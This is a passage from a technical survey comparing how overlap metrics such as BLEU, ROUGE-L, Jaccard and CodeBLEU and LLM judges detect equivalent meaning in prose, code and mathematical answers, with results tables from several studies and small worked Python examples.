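*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence and kept the result only if a language model scored it as natural. Most of these swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get enough pairs with the same meaning. Five people judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing.

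One of their examples is "flights from New York to Florida". Swapping the two places describes a different trip with the same words, so token F1 and Jaccard similarity are both 1. The true paraphrase "flights to Florida from NYC" has a token F1 of only 0.73. ROUGE-L accounts for word order but still scores the wrong trip higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.55. When the two sentences in every pair contain exactly the same words, all pairs tie on Jaccard and token F1, so both metrics have an AUC of 0.5.

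Zhang and colleagues did not test ROUGE or BLEU. Their closest equivalent is a small trained model that compares the single words and adjacent word pairs of two sentences. These are its accuracies, and those of BERT, on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora and on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions:

| | Quora pairs | PAWS pairs | PAWS pairs, after training on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
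| Word-based model | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "yes" every time would do about as well as either model did at first. BERT had learned from ordinary data to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning, and it unlearned this when trained on counterexamples. The word-based model could not, because its input contains too little information about word order.

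### Six kinds of change to prose

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested 18 similarity measures in the same way on both prose and code. They report 5,068 validated pairs, but their subset sizes do not add up to that number. They mention seven kinds of change to prose but describe and score only six. The prose consists of short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow, and people checked a sample of 163 pairs for each kind of change.

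The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. TF-IDF compares word counts and gives rare words more weight. Text-embedding-3-large is an OpenAI model that turns each text into an embedding, a vector meant to represent its meaning. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rated the similarity of each pair.

| | Synonyms | French translation | Negation | Antonyms | Shuffled words | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
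| Same meaning? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TF-IDF | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

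BLEU gives negated sentences a much higher average score than sentences with synonyms, as in the drug-safety example. METEOR, which also counts dictionary synonyms as matches, has the same problem, scoring 0.90 for negation and 0.44 for synonyms. Both LLMs rate the two kinds of equivalent pair higher than all four kinds of non-equivalent pair.

Overlap metrics did well on unrelated text, where BLEU and TF-IDF gave lower scores than either LLM. But the LLM scores are not very stable. In a later experiment with the same prompt, GPT-4o's average for unrelated text was 0.00 instead of 0.27. Asking it to reason step by step raised its scores for all six kinds of change, including those that should score low.

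The ROUGE-L row is doubtful because a shuffled sentence still contains all the words of the original. The two therefore share a common subsequence of at least one word, which gives a short sentence a score well above 0.00.

BLEU averaged 0.44 when words were replaced with synonyms and 0.71 when they were replaced with antonyms. Neither kind of replacement matches the original word, so the difference must come from how many words the two programs replaced, and where, rather than from any sensitivity to meaning.

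### Tracking how much text has changed

Overlap metrics are good at measuring how much text an edit removes or adds. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) deleted passages from long documents or inserted irrelevant ones, and scored each measure by how steadily its similarity fell as the change grew. Jaccard similarity scored 0.905 and ROUGE 0.875, ahead of the best embedding model at 0.794. Jaccard's high score follows from its formula, because removing a fraction $f$ of a text's distinct words lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original from 1 to $1-f$.

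The same measures did badly when small changes in wording altered the meaning and large ones preserved it. Goel and colleagues compared each document with a superficially altered copy (e.g. with typos or synonyms), a summary, and a copy whose meaning they had changed. A measure passed only if it ranked the three in that order, from most to least similar to the original. Jaccard passed in 16.3% of cases, ROUGE in 17.8% and the best embedding model in 31.9%. The test is hard for overlap metrics because a summary leaves out most of the document's words, while a copy with a few negations keeps nearly all of them.

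### The same design on code

Nikiema and colleagues used five kinds of program pairs and ran tests to check whether the two programs in each pair behaved the same way. CodeBERT is an embedding model trained on code.

| | Renamed or reformatted | Other programming language | Simple and complex solution | Operators or control flow changed | Different problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
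| CodeBERT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Text-embedding-3-large | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The LLMs separated meaning from wording less well in code than in prose. In prose, GPT-4o scored negated sentences 0.29 and synonym rewrites 0.72. In code, it scored programs with a changed operator or control flow 0.62, almost the same as simple and complex solutions to the same problem, which it scored 0.63. DeepSeek-V3 scored the altered programs higher than the alternative solutions, 0.78 to 0.71. Unrelated pairs were easier to identify in code, where both LLMs scored them 0.00.

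These ratings do not show that the LLMs would have misjudged equivalence. The LLMs were prompted to rate how similar the programs were, and two programs that differ in one operator are similar in an obvious sense. Both models are also from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist.

Nikiema and colleagues report no BLEU or ROUGE scores for code. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) tests these metrics on similar rewrites of short Python functions. Its test set has 1,860 equivalent pairs, made by renaming variables, inserting code that has no effect, swapping operands or converting loops. Of the 2,555 non-equivalent pairs, 850 differ by one small change, such as "+" to "−", and 1,705 consist of two unrelated functions.

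The reported metric is average precision. It is calculated by moving down the ranking, recording the share of pairs so far that are equivalent each time an equivalent pair appears, and averaging those shares. Random scores would get about 42%, the share of test pairs that are equivalent.

| | Average precision |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 50.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 48.5% |
| BLEU | 48.5% |
| CodeBLEU | 50.7% |
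| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% |

CodeBLEU adds comparisons of program structure and data flow to BLEU, but it was no better than ROUGE-1. Some LLMs also did badly, including the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, which got 34.1%, less than random scoring would get.

The overlap metrics seem to have been detecting similar wording rather than equivalence. A metric that ranked all 850 slightly altered programs first, then all the equivalent pairs, then all the unrelated ones would have an average precision of about 47%, close to the observed figures for BLEU and ROUGE. Its AUC would be 1,705/2,555, or 0.67, which looks like moderate success even though the metric would have ranked every altered program above every equivalent one.

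### A shared topic is not equivalence

Some studies test a metric by comparing its scores on real pairs and randomly mismatched ones. *RECOM* did this by shuffling the models' answers among 11,528 Reddit questions. Both conditions use the same answers, so their length and style cannot explain a difference in scores.

ROUGE-L averaged 16.7% to 21.8% for real pairs, depending on the model, and 11.7% to 12.8% for mismatched ones, so it clearly reflected some of the content. But scores barely differed between the five models, and the differences followed answer length. The two models that averaged 12 and 15 words per answer scored 21% to 22%, while the three that averaged 27 to 33 words scored 17% to 18%.

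The metric may separate the models only weakly because the models are about equally good. Three LLM judges also found little difference between them, particularly in how well the answers reflected people's replies, although the same judges rated the relevance of real answers at 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 and mismatched ones at 1.2.

*RECOM* describes beating the random baseline as necessary but not sufficient, since a metric can do so by detecting a shared topic. Two answers to "Does money buy happiness?" are likely to mention money and happiness whether they say yes or no. In a benchmark, the candidate and the reference both answer the same question, so they nearly always share a topic, and detecting it does not help decide whether they are equivalent.

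Most real pairs in *RECOM* are not equivalent. For example, a request for a new name for Earth has many good answers. An NLI model compared each sentence of the models' answers with each reply and found entailment in only 1.9% to 3.6% of cases. The NLI model had not been trained on Reddit, so the exact rates are uncertain, but ROUGE-L clearly did not separate equivalent from non-equivalent answers.

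Dristi and Dwyer (2025) measured how much the choice of non-equivalent pairs matters in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*. They used the same kind of equivalent programs throughout, comparing them first with solutions to different problems, then with slightly altered copies that gave different outputs. CrystalBLEU is a version of BLEU that ignores the most common word sequences.

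| | Equivalent programs | Different problems | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

CrystalBLEU appears to work very well when the non-equivalent programs solve different problems, with equivalent programs scoring 8.6 times as high on average. When the non-equivalent programs are altered copies, that ratio falls to 0.4, meaning the altered copies score higher on average than the equivalent programs. CrystalBLEU ignores common sequences, which removes the overlap that any two Python programs have, but an altered copy also shares rare sequences with the original.

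A high score for an altered copy is a mistake only if the aim is to detect equivalence. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) points out that a plagiarism detector should find copied code even when someone has changed what it does.

### Why the error rates do not transfer

Controlled rewrites prove that a metric can fail in a particular way, but the metric's error rate on them depends on how often the researchers included each kind of pair. For example, about 1,000 pairs in the original Quora data have exactly the same words, and a rule that treats identical words as identical meaning would be right on 80% of them. On the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, the same rule would be right less than a third of the time.

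The effect on AUC is easy to calculate. Let $h$ be the share of non-equivalent answers that are near copies of the reference. If the metric's AUC is $A_{\text{copy}}$ against these near copies and $A_{\text{other}}$ against all other non-equivalent answers, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-h)\,A_{\text{other}} + h\,A_{\text{copy}}.$$

If a metric has an AUC of 0.95 against ordinary wrong answers and 0.05 against near copies, its overall AUC is 0.905 when near copies make up 5% of the wrong answers and 0.5 when they make up half. A controlled test can estimate $A_{\text{copy}}$, the AUC against near copies, but $h$, their share of the wrong answers, has to be measured on answers that models actually gave.

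Existing results limit how large this share can be on short factual questions. In *The Illusion of Progress*, ROUGE-L had an average AUC of 0.878 on Llama's zero-shot answers. At that AUC, wrong answers that outscored every right answer could make up at most about 12% of all wrong answers on average, and only if ROUGE-L ranked the rest perfectly. Near copies such as "23 episodes" for "24 episodes" do occur in this data, but they cannot be common enough there to produce the near-random results of the controlled tests.

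## Code: overlap scores against tests and expert ratings

Near copies of the right answer are uncommon among short factual answers, but they are easy to produce in code, where one character can change what a program does. These two Python functions decide whether someone is a minor, and they disagree about an 18-year-old:

```python
def is_minor(age):
    return age < 18

def is_minor(age):
    return age <= 18
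```

The next two sort a list of whole numbers by different methods, and they always return the same result:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    return sorted(xs)

def sort_list(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        i = 0
        while i < len(out) and out[i] <= x:
            i += 1
        out.insert(i, x)
    return out
```

Suppose every name, number, operator, bracket and punctuation mark counts as a token. The two versions of `is_minor` have nine distinct tokens each and share eight, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. The sorting functions have 8 and 26 distinct tokens and share seven, so theirs is 7/27, or 0.26. All seven shared tokens come from the function's first line or the word "return", so the similarity would be just as high if one function reversed the list instead of sorting it.

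### What a test suite can establish

Functional equivalence requires the same output for every permitted input, so a single input can disprove it. For `is_minor`, the age 18 disproves it, but testing only 5, 17 and 40 would miss the difference. Tests can prove equivalence only if they cover every permitted input, which is possible for whole-number ages from 0 to 120. A list can have any length, so no finite number of tests can prove that the sorting functions always agree. A mathematical proof can show that they do, but no algorithm can decide whether every pair of programs is equivalent.

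Studies usually label two programs equivalent if both pass all of a benchmark's tests. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, inspected 72 pairs of programs on which a language model repeatedly disagreed with such labels, and found the label wrong in 17. In four of these, the model had detected a real difference that the tests missed. In the other 13, the task allowed several correct outputs, so two correct programs could print different ones. Such programs are not functionally equivalent, but they are equivalent answers because either would serve the asker.

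### CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, list the four parts of CodeBLEU, a metric from 2020 that normally gives them equal weight:

$$\mathrm{CodeBLEU} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{BLEU} + \mathrm{BLEU}_{\text{weighted}} + S + D\right).$$

Weighted BLEU counts keywords such as "return" more heavily than other tokens. $S$ is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the candidate's. A syntax tree records how the parts of a program are nested, for example a comparison inside a return statement. $D$ is the corresponding share for data flow, the record of which values each variable depends on.

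Renaming a variable hardly affects $S$ and $D$, so CodeBLEU tolerates new names better than BLEU. But changing "<" to "<=" may not affect them either, since the comparison stays in the same place and uses the same values. BLEU is 0.78 for the two versions of `is_minor`. If $S$ and $D$ are both 1, CodeBLEU is about 0.9, so including structural information gives the wrong function a higher score.

CrystalBLEU finds the most common n-grams in a large sample of code, removes them from both programs, and computes BLEU on the rest. Tests by Dristi and Dwyer showed that this lowers the scores of unrelated programs but has little effect on the scores of near copies.

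Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, illustrate the difficulty with four attempts at one task, which is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence:

| | Correct, variable renamed | Correct, different method | Wrong, one call missing | Wrong, empty function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.858 | 0.231 | 0.779 | 0.010 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.947 | 0.431 | 0.914 | 0.267 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.983 | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.052 |

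The program with the missing call crashes on every input, yet all three metrics score it above the correct program that uses a different method, so no threshold on any of them classifies all four programs correctly. CodeBLEU scores the two programs almost equally because it raises the correct program's score from 0.231 to 0.851.

### Agreement with test results

Tong and Zhang also measured how well overlap scores predict test results. They used HumanEval-X, a set of 164 introductory programming tasks with tests and reference solutions in several languages. Their own method, CodeJudge, has a language model analyse a program step by step and then turn the analysis into a yes or no. These are the Kendall correlations with passing the tests:

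| | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.230 | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.249 | 0.305 | 0.450 | 0.329 | 0.260 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.318 | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.384 | 0.268 |
| CodeJudge with GPT-3.5 | 0.638 | 0.580 | 0.707 | 0.591 | 0.543 |
| CodeJudge with Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.589 |

Both judges are old models, but even they seem far ahead of the formulas. Part of this lead is an artefact of the coefficient. If a share $p$ of the programs pass and no two overlap scores are tied, the usual version of Kendall's tau, which adjusts for ties, is

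$$\tau = (2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)}.$$

A perfect overlap metric would therefore reach a tau of only 0.71 when half the programs pass, and less at any other pass rate. A judge that answers yes or no can reach 1, because its verdicts have ties where the labels do.

Converting to AUC removes this difference. If half the programs pass, which roughly fits the judges' published accuracies, BLEU has an AUC of 0.66 for Java and 0.82 for Python, and CodeBLEU has 0.72 and 0.85. The AUC of a yes/no verdict is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. For the GPT-3.5 judge, it is about 0.82 for Java and 0.85 for Python. CodeBLEU therefore separated correct programs from wrong ones about as well as the judge did on the Python tasks.

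CodeBLEU would still make worse decisions than the judge. If its scores followed normal curves of equal width for passing and failing programs, an AUC of 0.85 would correspond to about 77% correct verdicts at the best threshold, compared with 85% for the judge.

The correlations may also make the overlap metrics look better than they are because they pool many tasks, as those in *BenGER* pool many models. An easy task often has one obvious solution, so most attempts resemble the reference and most pass.

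On harder tasks, the overlap metrics lost nearly all their value. Tong and Zhang tested 100 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench, which require calls to many software libraries:

| | HumanEval-X, average | BigCodeBench | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.306 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.318 | 0.117 | 0.035 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.362 | 0.173 | 0.135 |
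| CodeJudge with GPT-3.5 | 0.612 | 0.392 | 0.354 |

The low pass rate on competition problems cannot explain BLEU's result, although it does lower the highest possible tau. BLEU's AUC on APPS would be 0.52 if half the programs passed and 0.56 if one in twenty did, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A competition problem can have many correct solutions that look nothing alike, and a wrong solution often takes the right approach but mishandles a rare case.

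Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their system, SE-Jury, first called SWE-Judge, combines several ways of judging a program. One prompt asks for a score directly, another asks the model to reconsider that score, and others have it compare the program with the reference, invent tests and work out whether the program would pass them, or list what makes the reference correct. SE-Jury tries 57 combinations of these methods on ten labelled examples from each dataset and keeps the best one. The figures below are averages of Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients:

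| | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript | Go | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.537 | 0.321 | 0.445 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.072 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.566 | 0.413 | 0.427 | 0.454 | 0.347 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain prompt | 0.618 | 0.412 | 0.496 | 0.616 | 0.334 | 0.139 |
| SE-Jury | 0.754 | 0.626 | 0.688 | 0.617 | 0.578 | 0.430 |

With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-4o mini did no better than CodeBLEU on Java, Go and APPS. The more elaborate procedure improved its results a great deal on these sets, although the ten labelled examples gave the model an advantage over the formulas.

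### Agreement with expert ratings

Many programming tasks come without tests, so researchers ask developers to rate the code instead. Zhou and colleagues used four sets of such ratings. CoNaLa has short Python snippets that answer questions from Stack Overflow. Card2Code has programs that implement cards from the game Hearthstone. APR-Assess has 189 automatically generated bug fixes, and Summary-Assess has 1,611 descriptions of Java code, which are prose. The table gives Kendall's tau:

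| | CoNaLa (code) | Card2Code (code) | APR-Assess (code changes) | Summary-Assess (prose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.293 | 0.469 | 0.246 | 0.135 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.441 | 0.583 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| METEOR | 0.380 | 0.688 | 0.396 | 0.179 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.226 | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain prompt | 0.424 | 0.664 | 0.347 | 0.310 |
| SE-Jury | 0.603 | 0.704 | 0.775 | 0.357 |

On Card2Code, METEOR did better than the plain prompt and only slightly worse than SE-Jury. Programs for Hearthstone cards mostly follow one template and differ in details such as a card's name, cost and effect, so a program that shares more words with the reference usually gets more of these details right. The German legal exams in *BenGER* suited overlap metrics for a similar reason.

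Bug fixes are the opposite case, because a good fix and a bad one can both repeat most of the surrounding code and differ in one condition. SE-Jury's lead is largest on this task, although the coefficient again exaggerates it. Its three coefficients are all exactly 0.775, which suggests that it in effect gave yes/no verdicts and so was not subject to the ceiling of 0.71.

CodeBLEU agreed less with developers than BLEU did on all three sets of code, although it usually agreed more with test results. The short snippets in CoNaLa probably have too little structure for syntax trees and data flow to be informative.

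Differences between metrics can also come from how a program computes them. Tong and Zhang used the same CoNaLa ratings as Zhou and colleagues and report a similar tau for ROUGE-L (0.450 against 0.441) but a much higher one for BLEU (0.437 against 0.293). Differences in tokenisation and smoothing are the most likely explanation, since BLEU is very sensitive to both when texts are short.

On CoNaLa, CodeJudge with GPT-3.5 reached a tau of 0.457 when given the reference, which only matched the best overlap metric. It did clearly better without the reference, at 0.538. Tong and Zhang suggest that the reference led the model to focus on unimportant differences. But on the tasks with tests, including the reference always improved its results.

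Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, compared overlap metrics and judges on three tasks: translating a program into another programming language, writing a function from a description, and summarising code in words. For each task, they collected 150 responses from twelve models, and two people rated each response from 1 to 5. These are the Spearman correlations with the average rating:

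| | Translation (code) | Generation (code) | Summaries (prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| METEOR | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Agreement between the two raters | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The LLM judges did much better than the overlap scores on translation but much worse on summaries. On code generation, METEOR matched the better judge. With 150 responses, a difference of a few hundredths is not meaningful, but the gaps on translation and summaries are too large to be chance.

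However, the judges in this table saw only the task and the response, while the overlap metrics and the human raters also had the reference. This matters most for the summaries. The references were short comments like those programmers write above a function, but many models instead explained the code step by step. GPT-4o rated one such explanation 5 out of 5, while people gave it 2.75. ROUGE-L penalised these explanations simply for their length. A judge with the reference in its prompt could have identified the kind of summary wanted. SE-Jury, which uses the reference in most of its methods, had about twice the correlation of ROUGE-L on the summaries in Summary-Assess.

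Overlap did well on code generation in this study because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the functions mainly had to call given components with the right arguments, not implement a clever algorithm. A response that names the same components in the same way as the reference is probably right. For translation, the models tended to follow the original program line by line, whereas the reference was often an independent solution with a different structure, so correct translations did not resemble it.

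CrystalBLEU did not improve on BLEU overall. It had the higher correlation in only four of the 13 comparisons in the two 2025 studies, counting each language, benchmark and rated set separately.

### Prose, code and the choice of labels

Overlap metrics agreed with people less well on summaries, the only prose in these studies, than on generated code. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.18 on summaries and 0.44 and 0.58 on the two sets of generated code. In the data of Wang and colleagues, BLEU's agreement with people was 0.20 on summaries and 0.58 on generated code.

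Unreliable ratings explain only part of this. Random disagreement between raters lowers every correlation, and pairs of raters in Summary-Assess had an average Cohen's κ of only 0.16, compared with 0.26 on CoNaLa and 0.31 on Card2Code. But Wang and colleagues' two raters agreed almost equally well on summaries and generated code, and BLEU still did much worse on the summaries.

The performance of overlap scores varies as much within code as it does between code and prose, so knowing that the answers are code helps little in predicting how well a score will do. METEOR's correlation with ratings was 0.67 for code generation and 0.22 for code translation, with the same raters and scale. BLEU's correlation with test results on Python tasks was 0.446 for introductory problems and 0.035 for competition problems.

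Tests and ratings also measure different things. The program that crashes because of one missing call fails every test, but a developer could fix it in seconds and might rate it as useful. Overlap metrics score such near misses highly, which is a serious error if the tests are the standard and a smaller one if the ratings are. Overlap scores are therefore likely to agree better with the ratings than with the tests.

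Tong and Zhang's results do not show this. ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.450 both with test results on introductory Python tasks and with ratings on CoNaLa. Tau can reach at most 0.71 with yes/no test results and 0.89 with five equally common grades, so ROUGE-L came closer to its maximum with the tests. The two sets contain different programs, though, and a difference in difficulty could hide the effect of the label. A clean comparison would need both kinds of label on the same programs.

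These results best fit the explanation that overlap scores work better when correct answers vary little in form and wrong answers don't closely resemble them. Overlap did well on card programs and on functions built from named components, where a correct answer has to contain particular words. It did badly on competition problems, free translations and bug fixes. For the same reason, overlap metrics suit short factual answers better than long explanations in prose.

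### LLM judges on equivalent programs

A fair comparison with overlap metrics also requires measuring the LLM judge's own errors on code. Nikiema and colleagues had LLMs rate only how similar two programs were, whereas Sun and colleagues asked nine models whether two programs were equivalent, meaning that they always produce the same output. They also gave the models the problem that both programs were meant to solve.

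The programs were solutions that people had submitted to programming competitions in C++, Java and Python. Two correct solutions counted as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect one as non-equivalent. Each type of pair had 500 examples. The ranges below cover the different languages and combinations of languages:

| Share of correct verdicts | Equivalent, same language | Non-equivalent, same language | Equivalent, different languages | Non-equivalent, different languages |
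|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84% | 83–93% | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 91–94% | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2–3% | 100% | 1–2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, judged equivalence as well for pairs of code in different programming languages as for pairs in the same language. Word overlap is a weak signal for cross-language pairs because the keywords and standard functions differ even when the algorithm is the same. Mistral 7B labeled nearly every pair equivalent, so it was useless as a judge.

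Artificial rewrites are much easier for a judge. On 500 pairs from the benchmark of Maveli and colleagues, where BLEU and ROUGE had an average precision of only about 50%, o4-mini was right 97% of the time. On pairs of Python programs that either differed only in variable names or were not equivalent, it was right 91% of the time.

The LLM judge, like the overlap formulas, is less accurate on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest level, the share of equivalent pairs o4-mini accepted fell from 83% to 54%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33%. This lowers its AUC from about 0.89 to 0.60. An LLM judge is therefore not a reliable standard for competition-level code unless the model is much stronger than o4-mini.

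Sun and colleagues also ran o4-mini three times on 900 pairs, and its verdicts varied between runs on 18% of them. It disagreed with the label at least twice on 81 pairs, or 9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were both right on 19 of these 81 pairs and both wrong on 24. The 17 flawed labels were also among the 81, so about a fifth of o4-mini's apparent repeated errors were labeling mistakes. This proportion doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because these pairs were chosen for o4-mini's disagreement with the label.

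Of the 55 real errors, 21 came from careless tracing of the program, such as missing how a variable changes inside a loop. In 11 cases, the model saw that both programs used the same general method and declared them equivalent without checking the details. In another 11, it misunderstood a built-in function, for example by assuming which position a binary search returns when a list contains duplicates.

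### Whether surface similarity sways the judge

A judge that accepts programs because they look alike would share the weakness of overlap metrics and agree with them more often than it should. Sun and colleagues grouped the pairs by CodeBLEU score and compared the groups' acceptance rates. The Spearman correlation between CodeBLEU and o4-mini's acceptance rate was 0.87 among equivalent pairs. It was 0.70 among non-equivalent pairs, so the judge wrongly accepted programs more often when their structure was similar. Plain textual similarity had no significant effect on false acceptances.

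These correlations overstate the effect because they compare group averages, apparently of only about ten groups, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual pairs. A regression on 2,969 pairs gives a better idea of the effect's size. It predicts o4-mini's verdict from the correct label, the problem's difficulty, the programming language, the length of the programs and CodeBLEU.

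A one-unit rise in CodeBLEU (apparently one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.24. For an average pair of non-equivalent C++ programs, this would raise the chance of a false acceptance from about 12% to 15%. The odds of acceptance were about 43 times as high for equivalent pairs as for non-equivalent ones, so this judge's verdicts depended far more on what the programs do than on how similar their structure is.

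### Grouping sampled programs

Bouchard and colleagues used LLM verdicts on equivalence to estimate uncertainty. A model wrote an answer to a programming task and then ten more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which of them were functionally equivalent.

An NLI model works reasonably well for judging equivalence in prose, but it failed on code. It put nearly all the programs for a task into one group, and the AUROC for predicting correctness was mostly between 0.47 and 0.58.

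CodeBLEU was a better substitute. One uncertainty estimate is the share of the ten further programs that the judge calls equivalent to the original answer. Replacing these verdicts with the average CodeBLEU score between the original and the others gives an estimate without any judge. Averaged over five models, the results were:

| AUROC for predicting correctness | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged equivalent by the LLM | 0.853 | 0.668 |
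| Average CodeBLEU | 0.783 | 0.672 |

On Python, CodeBLEU's lead over chance was 80% as large as the judge's. This is close to the 82% to 86% for token F1 on three sets of short-answer questions in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. On Java, CodeBLEU did as well as the judge, but neither estimate was very good.

Such a result is possible even if CodeBLEU and the judge disagree about individual pairs. A confident model tends to write nearly the same program each time, so both the wording and the behaviour of its programs vary less. An uncertainty estimate can use either kind of variation.

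To check the judge, Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs in each group. Purity, which measures how consistently the programs within a group behave alike, was above 93% in every setting, so the judge seldom grouped programs that behaved differently. But purity does not measure how often the judge separated equivalent programs, because a judge that put every program in its own group would score 100%.

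In a separate check, the judge wrongly separated 10% to 18% of the Python programs from others that behaved the same. For SQL queries, the upper bound on this rate was 42% to 45%. According to Bouchard and colleagues, the wrong splits did not make the estimates worse at ranking right and wrong answers, but they would matter to anyone who needed the verdicts themselves.

### BLEU on the output of programs

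Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, report that BLEU is "surprisingly useful" for evaluating programming tasks. They had a model rewrite a program and then change it back, up to three times in a row, to see whether the program still worked. For example, the model might replace a multiplication with repeated addition and then restore the multiplication. They ran the original and final programs on 20 inputs and used BLEU to compare the two sets of outputs, not the source code.

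The resulting scores had Pearson correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with scores based on text embeddings. Both kinds of score use the same outputs, and the correlations are between the averages of eight models. They therefore show that the two measures rank models similarly, but not that either can identify equivalent programs. According to Hong and colleagues, the agreement is close because almost any measure can distinguish the two typical outcomes. A rewritten program usually either works perfectly and produces the same outputs as the original, or produces something entirely different or nothing at all.

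BLEU adds nothing useful in the remaining cases. If the two versions of `is_minor` run on the 20 ages from 10 to 29, their outputs differ only at 18, and the BLEU score for the two lists of outputs is 0.95. Checking whether the lists are identical takes less computation and shows that the functions are not equivalent.

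## Mathematics: overlap scores, symbolic checkers and LLM judges

Most answers to mathematical problems consist of some working and a final result. A program can often check whether two results have the same value. The working mixes prose with formulas, and two valid solutions may have little in common except the result.

Few studies have measured how well overlap scores predict equivalence in mathematics, probably because other methods that need little compute work better there. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) scores prose with metrics such as token F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU, but uses a test of mathematical equivalence for MATH. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a small trained classifier with a symbolic checker on mathematics, not with an overlap metric. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) scores short calculations by the symbols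 they share with the reference, but it uses the score to grade models and does not test the score itself. How well ROUGE, BLEU and Jaccard work on mathematics must therefore mostly be inferred from their formulas and from tests of plain string comparison.

### Final answers as strings

In the table below, each number, letter, symbol and bracket counts as one token. The last two rows are in LaTeX, the typesetting language most models use for formulas. In LaTeX, `\dfrac` prints a larger fraction than `\frac`.

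| Reference | Candidate | Equivalent? | Token F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| x = 12 | 12 | yes | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| x = 12 | x = 21 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | yes | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{3}` | no | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The wrong answer "x = 21" scores higher than two of the three right answers. The last two rows tie because each candidate differs from the reference in one token, so no threshold can separate a change of font size from a change of value.

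Tokenisation can make this worse. If a program splits numbers into digits, "x = 12" and "x = 21" contain the same tokens and score 1. SQuAD-style cleaning deletes punctuation, which turns 1/2 into 12 and −3 into 3. It also makes the intervals [0, 1] and (0, 1) identical, though only the first includes its endpoints.

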